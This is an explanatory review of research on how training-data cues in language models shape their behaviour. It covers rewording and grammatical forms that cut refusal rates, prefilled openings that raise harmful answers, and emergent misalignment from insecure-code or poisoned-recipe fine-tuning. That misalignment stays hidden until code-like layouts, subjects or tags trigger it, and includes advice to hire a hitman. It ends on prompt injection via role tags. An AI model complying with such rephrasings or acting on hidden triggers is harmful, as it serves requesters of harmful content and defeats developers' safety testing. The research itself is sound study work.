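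The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on FlanV2. OLMo-2-7B was the only model they knew had been trained on it. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Adam Zewe reported in MIT News that the researchers hoped to study reasoning models next, along with possible remedies such as training data with more varied templates.

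### The effect on refusals

A model learns to refuse harmful requests largely from examples in its post-training data, but some datasets contain no refusals. If the model associates the wording of such a dataset with answering, that wording might make it answer a harmful request too. Shaib and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with 1,000 harmful requests. The model refused only 40% of the unmodified requests. When the researchers added wording typical of a dataset without refusals, the rate fell to 2.5% in the strongest setting.

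The effect is large, but sentence structure is probably not the main cause. When the researchers kept the structure and replaced the added words with synonyms, the model refused 36% of the requests, almost as many as with nothing added. Random words in the same structure reduced refusals further, to 21%. If structure were the cue, all three versions should have had similar effects. The exact words seem to matter most, which makes this more like Tülu's response to phrases such as "Write a Python function".

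Wording from a mathematics dataset instead raised the refusal rate in eight of the ten settings, to as much as 79%, and lowered it in two. Shaib and colleagues describe mathematics wording as a weaker way of reducing refusals, and they mark two of the increases as decreases in the summary row of their table. If wording from harmless datasets simply made the model comply, mathematics wording would be expected to lower the refusal rate, because refusals should be rare in mathematics data.

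*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that harmless wording in refused training examples can come to trigger refusals, which suggests one possible reason for the increases. The mathematics wording might resemble wording from such examples. Alternatively, the unusual combination of a sum and a harmful request might trigger the refusals. Neither explanation has direct evidence in this case.

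A fall in refusals also doesn't measure how many harmful answers the model gave, because an answer that isn't a refusal may be useless or off topic. Shaib and colleagues print two clearly harmful answers but don't report how common such answers were.

### A follow-up on grammatical form

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that grammar affects refusals. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests, all written as commands, in seven other grammatical forms each, such as questions and plain statements, while keeping the same intent. They tested 16 chat models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a request as successful if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

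Every model was more vulnerable to at least one other form than to commands. The increase for the most effective form ranged from 15 percentage points for the largest Tülu 3 model tested to 71 for Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland. In three families, the larger of the two models tested had the greater increase.

Klerings and colleagues built a simple classifier that used a model's hidden states to separate harmful commands from similar-looking harmless ones. It was about 70% accurate for commands and about as accurate for the other forms. The information was about as available inside the model in each case, so the models had not simply failed to recognise the harm. They acted on that information less often when the request was not a command.

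Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has a feature that responds to commands. Artificially strengthening this feature made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered and that was not phrased as a command. Strengthening three randomly chosen features instead produced a refusal 18% of the time on average. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked harmful. However, a separate test showed no sign that command form alone leads to refusals of everyday requests. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a combination of apparent harm and grammatical form.

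This intervention is much closer to the proposed cause than anything in Shaib and colleagues' refusal experiment. Exactly what the feature represents is still uncertain, because its description was generated automatically, like those of the verse neurons in Llama.

Klerings and colleagues then examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, Apertus and Tülu 3. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question, and found that 59% to 87% were commands at every stage of training. To test whether this imbalance causes the problem, they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tülu's supervised data, with different versions of the safety examples.

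When all the safety examples were commands, none of the harmful commands succeeded, but 85% of harmful requests in the most effective other form did. When the examples used a mix of forms, that rate fell to 8%, and scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed.

Klerings and colleagues describe this as a fall in the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%, but those figures are for the form that had been worst before. With the mixed examples, the worst form was the plain command, whose success rate rose from 0% to 23%. They suggest it rose because the mixture included fewer safety examples written as commands, and because most of the remaining data still consisted of commands that the model learned to obey.

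## Opening words that call up one kind of training document

Murray and colleagues, and Klerings and colleagues, looked for the cause of a habit by changing post-training data and retraining the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this at an earlier stage of training in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They worked mainly with the *base* version of Olmo-3-7B, which has had pretraining but no post-training. Ai2 has released the model's training data and intermediate versions, so the researchers could change a word throughout part of the data, repeat that part of the training and see what effect the word then had.

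### Supplying the first words of an answer

A model normally writes the opening of its answer itself, and the rest then depends on that opening. If x is the prompt, c the opening and y the rest, the probability of the whole answer is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the probability that the model begins with c, and the second is the probability that it then continues with y. In *prefilling*, a researcher supplies c as the start of the answer and lets the model continue. This doesn't change the model's weights, and it removes the first factor, so any change in accuracy comes from how the model continues.

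To find good openings, Wang and colleagues collected the 20 that Olmo was most likely to write, each one or two tokens long. They sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with every opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. This method needs no answer key. It chose a paragraph break followed by "Okay". (The break came with a full stop, because the prompt ended without one.)

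On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this opening raised Olmo's accuracy from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The prompt already told the model to solve the problem step by step, so the opening had an effect beyond that instruction. Accuracy also rose from 45% to 86% on GSM8K's school word problems and from 50% to 70% on a programming test. For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright," instead, which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72% to 87%.

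In one problem, Olmo had to work out how many students attend a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. When its answer opened with the word "Answer", Olmo wrote 1002 and stopped. When its answer opened with "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the right number, 1251.

Longer answers only partly explain the advantage of opening with "Okay". Some other openings led to answers about twice as long, yet the model scored lower with them than with no opening supplied. The advantage also remained when the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, at limits of 1,000 tokens or more.

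The two parts of the opening have much the same effect. The paragraph break alone gave 77% and "Okay" gave 75%. This makes sense because, when Olmo generates the opening paragraph break itself, the next word is "Okay" 95% of the time. Paragraph breaks seem to matter in reasoning models too. *Speculative Thinking* (2025) found that in one such model, over 80% of uses of "wait" came straight after a paragraph break.

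Reinforcement learning mainly changed the first factor in the formula, raising the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues then had one model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other finish the answer. The base model scored 78% when continuing the trained model's openings. The trained model scored only 44% when continuing the base model's openings, barely better than the base model on its own. *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* similarly argues that reasoning models use abilities the base model already had.

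Many of the base model's wrong answers come from starting the wrong kind of document. The model can solve the problem, but it begins its answer as if it were filling in a quiz sheet.

### Editing the training data

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's data. These traces are worked solutions written by other AI models, including false starts and checks. Olmo is trained on them during *mid-training*, a later and much shorter stage of pretraining that uses more carefully selected text. This suggests that the cue came from these traces, but the evidence is only a correlation.

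Wang and colleagues therefore ran mid-training three times from the same starting point, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. The first run used the original text. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after each run.

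| Opening supplied | Original text | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" renamed, then used for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

All of these scores are low because the runs covered only a tenth of Olmo's usual mid-training and the researchers allowed shorter answers. In one full run with the renamed text, "Chicken" gave 77%, compared with 18% for the unedited model at the same stage.

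Given an expression to factorise and the opening "Chicken", the model trained on the original text made up a problem about chicken nuggets that come in sets of 6, 9 or 12. After the renaming, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. With the opening "Okay" in the third run, the model ignored the expression and instead wrote and answered a new question about a linear equation.

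The researchers caused this last error deliberately. "Okay" had become a reliable sign of a new question in one kind of document, so when they put it at the start of a solution, the model wrote a question there too.

Giving the cue a new meaning proved much easier than deleting it. In the second run, the word "okay" never appeared in mid-training, and the probability that the model would write it after the paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. But when the researchers supplied the word, it worked as well as before. Wang and colleagues point out that the cue had already helped before mid-training, which may be why it survived. Something similar may have happened when Rosser and Lee filtered training data and found that most habits remained.

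The cue also comes partly from text other than the traces. "Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet it gave 30% with the original text, about as much as "Okay". Presumably the model has learned from ordinary writing that people say "hmm" when they are about to think aloud, and it treats the two words alike. Ordinary writing doesn't link "chicken" to thinking aloud, so that word is a better test of what mid-training alone can do.

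Accuracy with no opening also rose after the edits, from 14% to 23% and 27%, so the edits evidently did more than swap one word for another. The edited models more often began with "To", as in "To solve this", but Wang and colleagues don't claim that this caused the rise. The rise of about 10 points is too small to account for the 35 points that "Chicken" gained.

Renaming "alright" to "duck" produced the same pattern, which also appeared in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. When reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens, renaming still raised SmolLM3's score with "Chicken" from 1% to 12%. When they made up 10%, the score rose from 1% to 26%.

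Attention patterns in finished reasoning models are consistent with the results of the data edits. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mid-Think* that in Qwen3-8B, "Okay" drew more attention from later tokens than any other part of the opening. In a model whose training traces begin "We need", most of that attention went to "We". Attention patterns are weak evidence of cause, and these two models differ in other ways.

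Wang and colleagues also tried this with an instruction. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training data, then put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt without supplying any part of the answer. Accuracy with this phrase was 6% for the model trained on the original text and 17% for the model trained on the edited text. With "Think step by step", the accuracies were 12% and 15%, respectively. A phrase that describes no method can therefore work as a reasoning instruction if it appeared in training where "step by step" normally would. This doesn't rule out that the real instruction also helps because of its meaning.

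### Which documents the answers resemble

Each opening produced its own style of answer. To find out whether these styles matched particular kinds of training document, Wang and colleagues collected 48,496 hidden states from 12,738 documents in eight groups, such as reasoning traces, code and web pages. For each hidden state they took from the model's answers, they found the ten most similar states in the collection. If eight of the ten came from reasoning traces, the share for that group was 0.8. They averaged these shares and compared them with the averages for answers that had no supplied opening.

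| Opening | Correct answers | Median length in tokens | Documents the answers moved towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 740 | (baseline) |
| "Okay" | 77% | 1,488 | Reasoning traces |
| "To" | 57% | 368 | Mathematical explanations |
| "Answer" | 17% | 5 | Short questions and answers |
| "Problem" | 6% | 722 | Descriptions of how to approach a problem |

Phrases for checking one's work, such as "let me verify", appeared in 97% of the answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". In one answer that began with "Problem", the model restated the task under a heading, gave a "fine-grained rationale" and listed the steps, but never carried them out. It had apparently reproduced a type of document whose readers don't need the result.

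This comparison is weaker evidence about causes than the data edits. A hidden state depends on the text around it, so an answer full of "Wait, let me double-check" will resemble a reasoning trace whatever prompted it. The groups also overlap. The researchers correctly guessed a training state's group from its ten neighbours 67% of the time. Reasoning traces already had a share of 0.66 without a supplied opening, so "Okay" strengthened an existing resemblance.

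The comparison is more convincing when combined with the edits. For answers that began with "Chicken", the share from reasoning traces was 0.36 before the renaming and 0.79 afterwards, about the same as for "Okay".

### Where the cue stands and what surrounds it

A word's effect can depend on where it appears. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of one of the first six paragraphs of an answer. Accuracy was 69–71% when the word was in the first or second paragraph and 23–30% when it was in the third to sixth, compared with 38% without any insertion. The hidden states moved towards those of reasoning traces at every position, but the change lasted through the next 128 tokens only for insertions in the first two paragraphs.

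Perhaps an answer has a definite form by the third paragraph, such as a list of steps, and one word can't change it. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of distance from the start. A result from SmolLM3 shows the role of context more clearly. After the researchers tied "Okay" to questions, the word called up its old association 2% of the time after a paragraph break, but still 25% of the time after the marker that opens a reasoning trace in that model's data. The redirected examples had contained "Okay" only at ordinary paragraph breaks, and the old association survived everywhere else.

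"Chicken" also kept its ordinary meaning in most sentences. After the renaming, the model continued "A chicken is a" with "bird", and "She roasted the chicken" with "and made a salad". The exceptions were in positions where "Okay" had often appeared in the original text. At the start of a paragraph, "Chicken" led the model to deliberate, and within paragraphs it did so in about half of the sentences it opened.

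The words after the cue also matter. The researchers ran the model on existing web pages in which a paragraph begins with "Okay". At that word, the share of similar states that came from reasoning traces jumped to 0.79, but within eight tokens it had dropped to 0.05. In the model's own mathematical answers, the share was still 0.77 after 255 tokens. On the web pages, a few ordinary words outweighed one misleading cue, much as the formula for an ideal reader would suggest.

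This suggests that misfires are more likely when a model is writing than when it is reading. When a model reads a web page, the next words are already there and soon correct a wrong guess about the genre. When it writes, it has to supply those words itself, and if it takes them from the wrong genre, they become further evidence for that genre and the error continues. Wang and colleagues give an example from the model trained on the original text. Given "The recipe is simple." and a new paragraph that began with "Okay", it continued "let's see. The user wants to make a simple recipe." Although there was no user, the model had switched from a recipe to an assistant's reasoning about a request.

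A second risk factor is a point where the text so far leaves several continuations open. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues call this a fork in the road in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026). They trained small models to find a route through a graph that branches at the first step, and showed them only successful routes. By the end of training, the models were highly confident in their first step, and about as confident when it was wrong. The start of an answer is often such a fork. For example, a mathematics problem doesn't determine whether a worked solution or just a number comes next.

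An opening word may keep its effect through a good deal of later text if that text suits both genres. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took the first 200 tokens of solutions that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only the first token to "To" or "First", and let the model continue. With "To", the smallest model's remaining reasoning on GSM8K math problems shrank from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. On programming problems, the reasoning shortened by only 5–13%. The opposite change, from "To" or "First" to "Okay" or "Alright", made the reasoning longer.

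Liu and colleagues also compared the models' predictions at each position under two different openings. About a tenth of the positions accounted for most of the difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between outputs that opened with "First" and those that opened with "Okay" shrank by 51–96%.

The diff marker fits the pattern less well, because "@@" disrupted a line break in the middle of plain prose, where the text on both sides clearly showed the genre. One possible reason is that the counting heads are in the first layers of the network, where a token's representation contains little information about the surrounding text. The hidden states in the "Okay" study come from layer 24, by which point the model has processed more of the context. If this is the reason, habits applied in early layers should be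 the most likely to appear in the wrong kind of text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Openings and harmful requests

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the opening changes which requests Olmo refuses. They used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set for measuring over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, each a single English question.

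The safe prompts fall into ten types, with 25 prompts in each. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning, or a figure of speech such as killing time at an airport. Others ask about harmless targets, harmless settings such as video games, definitions of alarming words, or historical events. One type asks about real discrimination against a nonsensical group, such as why white grapes should not have children, and another asks about nonsensical discrimination against a real group. The last two types ask for private details, one about public figures and places and the other about fictional characters.

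Röttger and colleagues wrote the unsafe prompts by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. There are 200 unsafe prompts, not 250, because each one in the discrimination and privacy types serves as the contrast for two safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues built the unsafe prompts to check the results on the safe ones, and warn that the unsafe prompts are not a full evaluation of a model's safety.

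Olmo answered every prompt eight times with each opening, and a separate model judged the answers. With no opening supplied, Olmo refused 56% of the unsafe requests, and 27% of its answers to them were harmful. An opening apology made it refuse nearly all the unsafe requests, but also 89% of the safe ones.

In the most striking comparison, changing only the punctuation and spacing of one opening word raised the share of harmful answers to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4% and lowered the refusal rate from 82% to 38%. With the safer form, the model usually wrote some thoughts about the request before responding, for instance that it was serious and illegal. With the other form, it tended to reply immediately.

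A person reads the two forms as the same word, but the model receives different tokens, which may well come from different kinds of document. For one form, all of the nearest training states at the opening came from reasoning traces, compared with only a quarter for the other. So a safety test that uses one version of a prompt or opening may provide little evidence about how the model responds to another version that looks almost identical.

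Whether the harmful answers are misfires is debatable. Spacing doesn't change whether a request is harmful, so the cue should be irrelevant. But a base model has had no training as an assistant, and an opening that sounds willing is evidence that a willing reply follows, so an ideal reader of the same training data might continue the same way. The judge's label is also broad, since it covers answers that only begin to comply or that repeat the request.

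The benefit of the safer form also depends on the model. With that form, the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B refused unsafe requests less often.

### Models in which the openings did little

Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama 3.1 8B. With the prompt used for Olmo, 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grading program could find, and accuracy stayed at 2% or less. When they added worked examples to the prompt, the model scored 19%, and every opening they tried lowered that score. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained further on mathematics and writes full solutions anyway, the opening "Okay" lowered accuracy from 63% to 60%.

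They expect such differences if cues come from training data. Olmo and SmolLM3 both learned from large numbers of synthetic traces that open in nearly the same way, so the effect may be unusually strong in them. The reinforcement learning in these experiments also started directly from a base model. Developers of commercial models put several stages of post-training between the base model and reinforcement learning, and these stages may add abilities that no opening could call up.

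A good opening also helps less after post-training. Starting with "Okay" raised the score of Olmo's chat version by less than two points and did not raise that of its reasoning version. A bad opening can still lower accuracy. When the researchers made the post-trained Qwen3 models begin their reasoning with the "To" openings that had suited the base versions, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 10 points in the 4B model and 7 in the 14B model, and the answers shrank to about a third of their usual length.

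## Code habits in ordinary conversation, and word meanings in code

Wang and colleagues wrote the start of an answer themselves, but a model can also start the wrong kind of text, such as a tool call, on its own. A *tool call* is a short message that a model writes to a program, for example to look up a software vulnerability in a database or run a command. It often begins with a special marker and continues in JSON, a data format in which braces enclose pairs of names and values.

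### Tool calls that nobody needed

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares two small Spanish-language models for computer security work. The smaller one has about 660 million parameters and was trained on a single mixture of roughly 65% code and technical text and 34% Spanish prose. Only about 0.1% of the mixture was formatted as conversations with an assistant. The larger one, with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained mostly on web pages and then went through a separate training stage that included many examples of tool use.

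Only the code-heavy model learned to call tools from its few examples. On 269 prompts from the tool-use training data, it wrote a valid call 93% of the time, compared with 10% for the web-heavy model. The code-heavy model usually composed a sensible command of its own instead of copying the one from training.

But it also called tools unnecessarily. Santillana tested it on 48 general security questions that needed no tool, and it answered only 17 (35.4%) without a call. Another 23 questions mentioned something like a vulnerability's identifier or a shell command but asked only about a concept. The model answered just two of these (8.7%) without a call, though this figure is imprecise because there were so few questions (95% interval 2% to 27%).

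Santillana's explanation concerns individual tokens. Braces, colons and quotation marks around short names are very common in code and rare in prose, so a code-heavy model gives them a high probability even in a neutral context. Small differences at each token compound over a call. For example, using invented figures, a model that gives each of ten such tokens a probability of 0.9 will produce all ten 35% of the time, compared with 0.1% at a probability of 0.5. A model also learns from code that brackets must close and quotation marks must pair up. On this account, the few conversations in the mixture only had to connect an already probable kind of text to the start of an assistant's turn, and the model never learned from them when a call was appropriate.

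One training example supports this. Its instructions explicitly prohibited tool calls, but the model made one at each of the 15 saved stages of training. The marker that opens a call was about as probable in this example as in examples that required a call.

Other results suggest that the habit's strength varies with context. The rate of unneeded calls rose from 65% on the general questions to 91% on those that mentioned an identifier or a command, so the content of the question had some influence. In a separate test with simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, the model wrote fluent Spanish, though it never gave the answer.

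The conversation data may explain more of the tool-calling habit than the code does. The opening marker is a reserved token that ordinary code doesn't contain, so the model must have learned to produce it from the conversations. If nearly all the assistant's turns in those conversations were tool calls, even an ideal predictor would call a tool at nearly every turn. The habit would then come from one small dataset, much like the unrequested code that Tülu 3 writes in reply to formal wording.

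Two further experiments favour this explanation. When Santillana trained the code-heavy model on more tool-use examples, it made unneeded calls on 70 of 72 prompts. Brief training of a similar kind also taught the web-heavy model to call tools, and it then made unneeded calls on 33% of the general questions and 78% of those with identifiers or commands. The error therefore does not require a code-heavy mixture, although such a mixture may explain why the smaller model learned the format from so few examples.

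The two models also differ in size, amount of training and order of training data, and Santillana trained each only once. The smaller model's training stopped at 64% of its planned length. A proper test of the account would vary only the share of code and measure the probability of brackets in plain prose, which this comparison doesn't do.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes a simpler case of a code habit spreading to conversation. Betley, Warncke and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model that Alibaba had built for programming, on 6,000 coding tasks. It then replied to every question with code, even when they asked what it would do as ruler of the world. This happened whether or not the code in the training answers was secure. The model's chat version could still answer in prose after the same training, presumably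 because its earlier post-training had taught it to hold a conversation.

### Insecure code and answers laid out like code

In their main experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning that another language model judged them seriously at odds with human values. For example, the model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

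Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Learning to write insecure code therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause the behavior. Betley and colleagues suggest that the behavior depends on the intention that the training answers imply.

The layout of the answer also made a large difference. Requiring answers to the same eight questions in JSON or as a Python string (text in quotation marks inside a program) increased the rate of misaligned answers from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise at 20% to 65% when a prompt evokes the coding context. The Python layout also produced misaligned answers from fine-tuned models that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions.

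Text other than code can also be the cue. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the training data. Misaligned answers were most common when the question began with a few numbers and asked for a comma-separated list, as the training prompts did. The effect seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data.

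### What harmless training data removes

Real post-training data would contain far more harmless examples than insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They asked the models the eight questions both without special instructions and with a system prompt to fill in a template and answer as a Python string.

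| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, Python layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When its answers had to look like code, GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code behaved nearly as badly as GPT-4o trained on one with 90%. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the harmless data had solved the problem.

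Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on insecure code both shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and links the bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data directly counters the general shift but leaves the link mostly intact, because those conversations contain few code templates. The formula for an ideal predictor of post-training data would also suggest this result, since in such a mixture the layout of a prompt shows which dataset it resembles.

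A model can form such a link even when its fine-tuning data contains no harmless examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models only on harmful medical advice, with each prompt ending in an instruction to respond inside a pair of start and end tags. When later prompts included this instruction, 12–23% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1% when it was absent. The harmless behaviour must have come from the models' earlier training, which the fine-tuning had evidently not overwritten for prompts without the instruction.

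Harmless training worked much better after the insecure code than mixed in with it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on ordinary questions and to 0.41% with the Python layout. They present this as another case of hidden misalignment, and the remaining misaligned answers did come mostly from the coding prompt. But 0.41% is about one-fiftieth of the rate for the mixture with 20% insecure code, so the harmless training also removed most of the conditional misalignment.

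### A genre cue or a change of character

Training on insecure code seems to have changed the model's general character. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 20% of plain questions, including advice to hire a hitman, which is unrelated to programming. A bad coding habit that the model applies wherever it sees something like code could explain the layout results, but it wouldn't explain these answers.

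Results from training on prose support this view. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that incorrect advice in areas such as health caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Betley and colleagues report that the same work identified a "toxic persona" feature, which such training strengthens and which then activates on questions unrelated to coding.

Advice and code differ in format as well as content, though, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) varied the format of prompts for medical advice, unpopular opinions about art and insecure code, while keeping their subjects the same. Format alone had a large effect on how much misalignment the training produced. Some of the extra harm from bad advice may therefore come from its format, which is closer than that of code to the format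 of the test questions.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that the cue can be a subject instead of a format. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were for other dishes and were safe. The model answered the ordinary versions of the test questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The recipes were all in the same style, so the model could not have used genre to distinguish the harmful ones.

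The best reading of these results is that fine-tuning creates a harmful character, and that cues from the training data affect how readily it appears. When such a cue is present, the model writes bad code or poisonous recipes, and it also gives harmful advice, endorses extreme views and deceives users on other subjects.

Unrequested security flaws were already wrong in the coding tasks, so this is not strictly a misfire. But it shows that a layout can bring out much more than the formatting habits of the kind of text it comes from.

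A cue can trigger the behavior it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. With the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", they did so at a substantial rate, apparently because the words it shared with the training prompt had more effect than "never". Results varied a lot between training runs.

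The new tests also weaken the evidence from one of the original controls, in which models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for seemed safe. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question included wording similar to the training prompts, about preparing material for a class, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A legitimate request in the training prompts therefore prevents misalignment on ordinary questions, but in at least one model it does not fully prevent misalignment on questions that resemble those prompts.

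### Judging programs by their names

Language models can also apply the habits of prose to code. The meaning of prose depends on the meanings of its words, but the names of variables and functions in a program are mostly arbitrary. If a programmer renames a function from "sort_list" to "bake_cake" and updates every reference to it, the program will still do the same thing.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used this fact to test how far language models rely on names. Their method, Face/Off, renames the functions, parameters and variables that a piece of code defines for itself and leaves the operations unchanged. They compared the original names with three replacements:

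- Similar names have roughly the same meaning as the originals.
- Placeholders, such as "func0" and "var1", have almost no meaning.
- Misleading names come from an unrelated program.

The researchers checked that the structure of the code was otherwise identical. One task was to decide whether a description matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct description 77% of the time with the original names, 59% with placeholders and 39% with misleading names. It still rejected nearly all of the wrong descriptions.

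These figures alone don't show that the names misled the model, since it could have become less willing to say yes to any unusual code. A second version of the task rules this out by making the model choose between the correct description and a description of the program the misleading names came from. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
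|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

This is the most convincing result in the study. With placeholder names, three of the models were right almost every time, so the operations must have given them enough information to choose. When the names suggested the other program, the same models chose that program's description in 21–27% of cases.

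The results on code completion are harder to interpret. In one example, a function began by computing an average, the first step in calculating the mean absolute deviation. After the researchers renamed the function "even_odd_count", GPT-3.5 continued it with code that counted even and odd numbers. They scored this as a failure because it no longer solved the original problem. But they hadn't shown the model the description of that problem, and a function's name is good evidence of what its unwritten part should do, so a human programmer might well have continued it the same way.

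Shen and colleagues also examined names that come from outside the code, such as those of library functions. Renaming these could break the program, so they added a line that gave the function a new local name. The added line might itself confuse a model, so as a control they inserted similar *dead code*, which doesn't change what the program does, and left the outside names visible.

In programs that already had placeholders for local names and added dead code, moving the outside names away from where the program uses them lowered accuracy on matching descriptions by another 2–4 percentage points. Adding dead code to programs with their original names changed accuracy by less than one point for three models but lowered GPT-3.5's from 78% to 64%. The control applies only to outside names. The main experiment didn't need it because renaming local variables adds no code.

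In another control, the researchers chose 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, was clear from the surrounding code. Replacing the original name with a placeholder or a name that suggested a different type changed accuracy by at most about three points, and sometimes raised it. None of these changes was statistically reliable. The models seem to rely on names mainly when they have to judge a program's overall purpose.

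Shen and colleagues tried warning the models by showing them examples with altered names and telling them to replace names with placeholders before answering. This recovered only part of the loss on summaries of code with misleading names. Training smaller models on code with placeholders also helped, but it made them somewhat worse on code with normal names. All four models in the table date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

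It is also unclear whether models carry any habit from prose to code. Most programmers choose descriptive names, so a model could learn from code alone to trust them. In that case, a model misled by a name would be relying on a spurious correlation within one genre. Names whose technical and everyday meanings differ, such as "tree" or "thread", might help separate the two explanations. If everyday meanings misled models even where programmers consistently use the technical ones, the habit would more likely come from prose.

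### Markup and log fragments

There is much less evidence about fragments of markup in ordinary text. The start and end tags in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* had a large effect, but only because the researchers had attached them to harmful answers in training, which made them work like a planted trigger. The experiment doesn't show how tags affect a model whose training data included them only in ordinary web pages.

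Gurnee and colleagues' test of two-character strings in a single prose passage is still the closest measurement of that kind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Russian reply to a prompt with tags is only an anecdote so far.

None of these studies inserted a line from an error log into prose. Log lines would suit such a test because their timestamps and severity labels are distinctive and people often paste them into otherwise ordinary messages when asking for help.

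## Writing style that overrides the label on a text

A language model receives a whole conversation as one string of tokens, which can contain the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages the model has fetched and the model's own earlier writing. The model has to separate these sources, just as it has to separate a user's own words from an error log pasted into the same message.

### Role tags and the authority they carry

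Software marks the parts of the string with *role tags*, which show where each part comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these tags to a trick people used with early models. A model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Later models use special tags instead, which the provider's software inserts and users normally cannot type.

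Many current models distinguish five roles:

- *System* text contains the developer's instructions, which take priority over the user's.
- *User* text contains requests that the model should normally follow.
- *Tool* text, such as a web page or a program's output, is information to use and not a source of orders.
- *Assistant* text is what the model has already said to the user.
- *Reasoning* text is the model's own working, and the model is supposed to act on its conclusions.

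Reasoning has its own role because one reward can't easily encourage both a short, clean answer and useful working, which may be long and full of dead ends. Separate training has given reasoning a recognisable style that few people use when writing to each other. For example, when asked how to grow tomatoes, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote in its reasoning, "Must keep it a few sentences, maybe bullet points."

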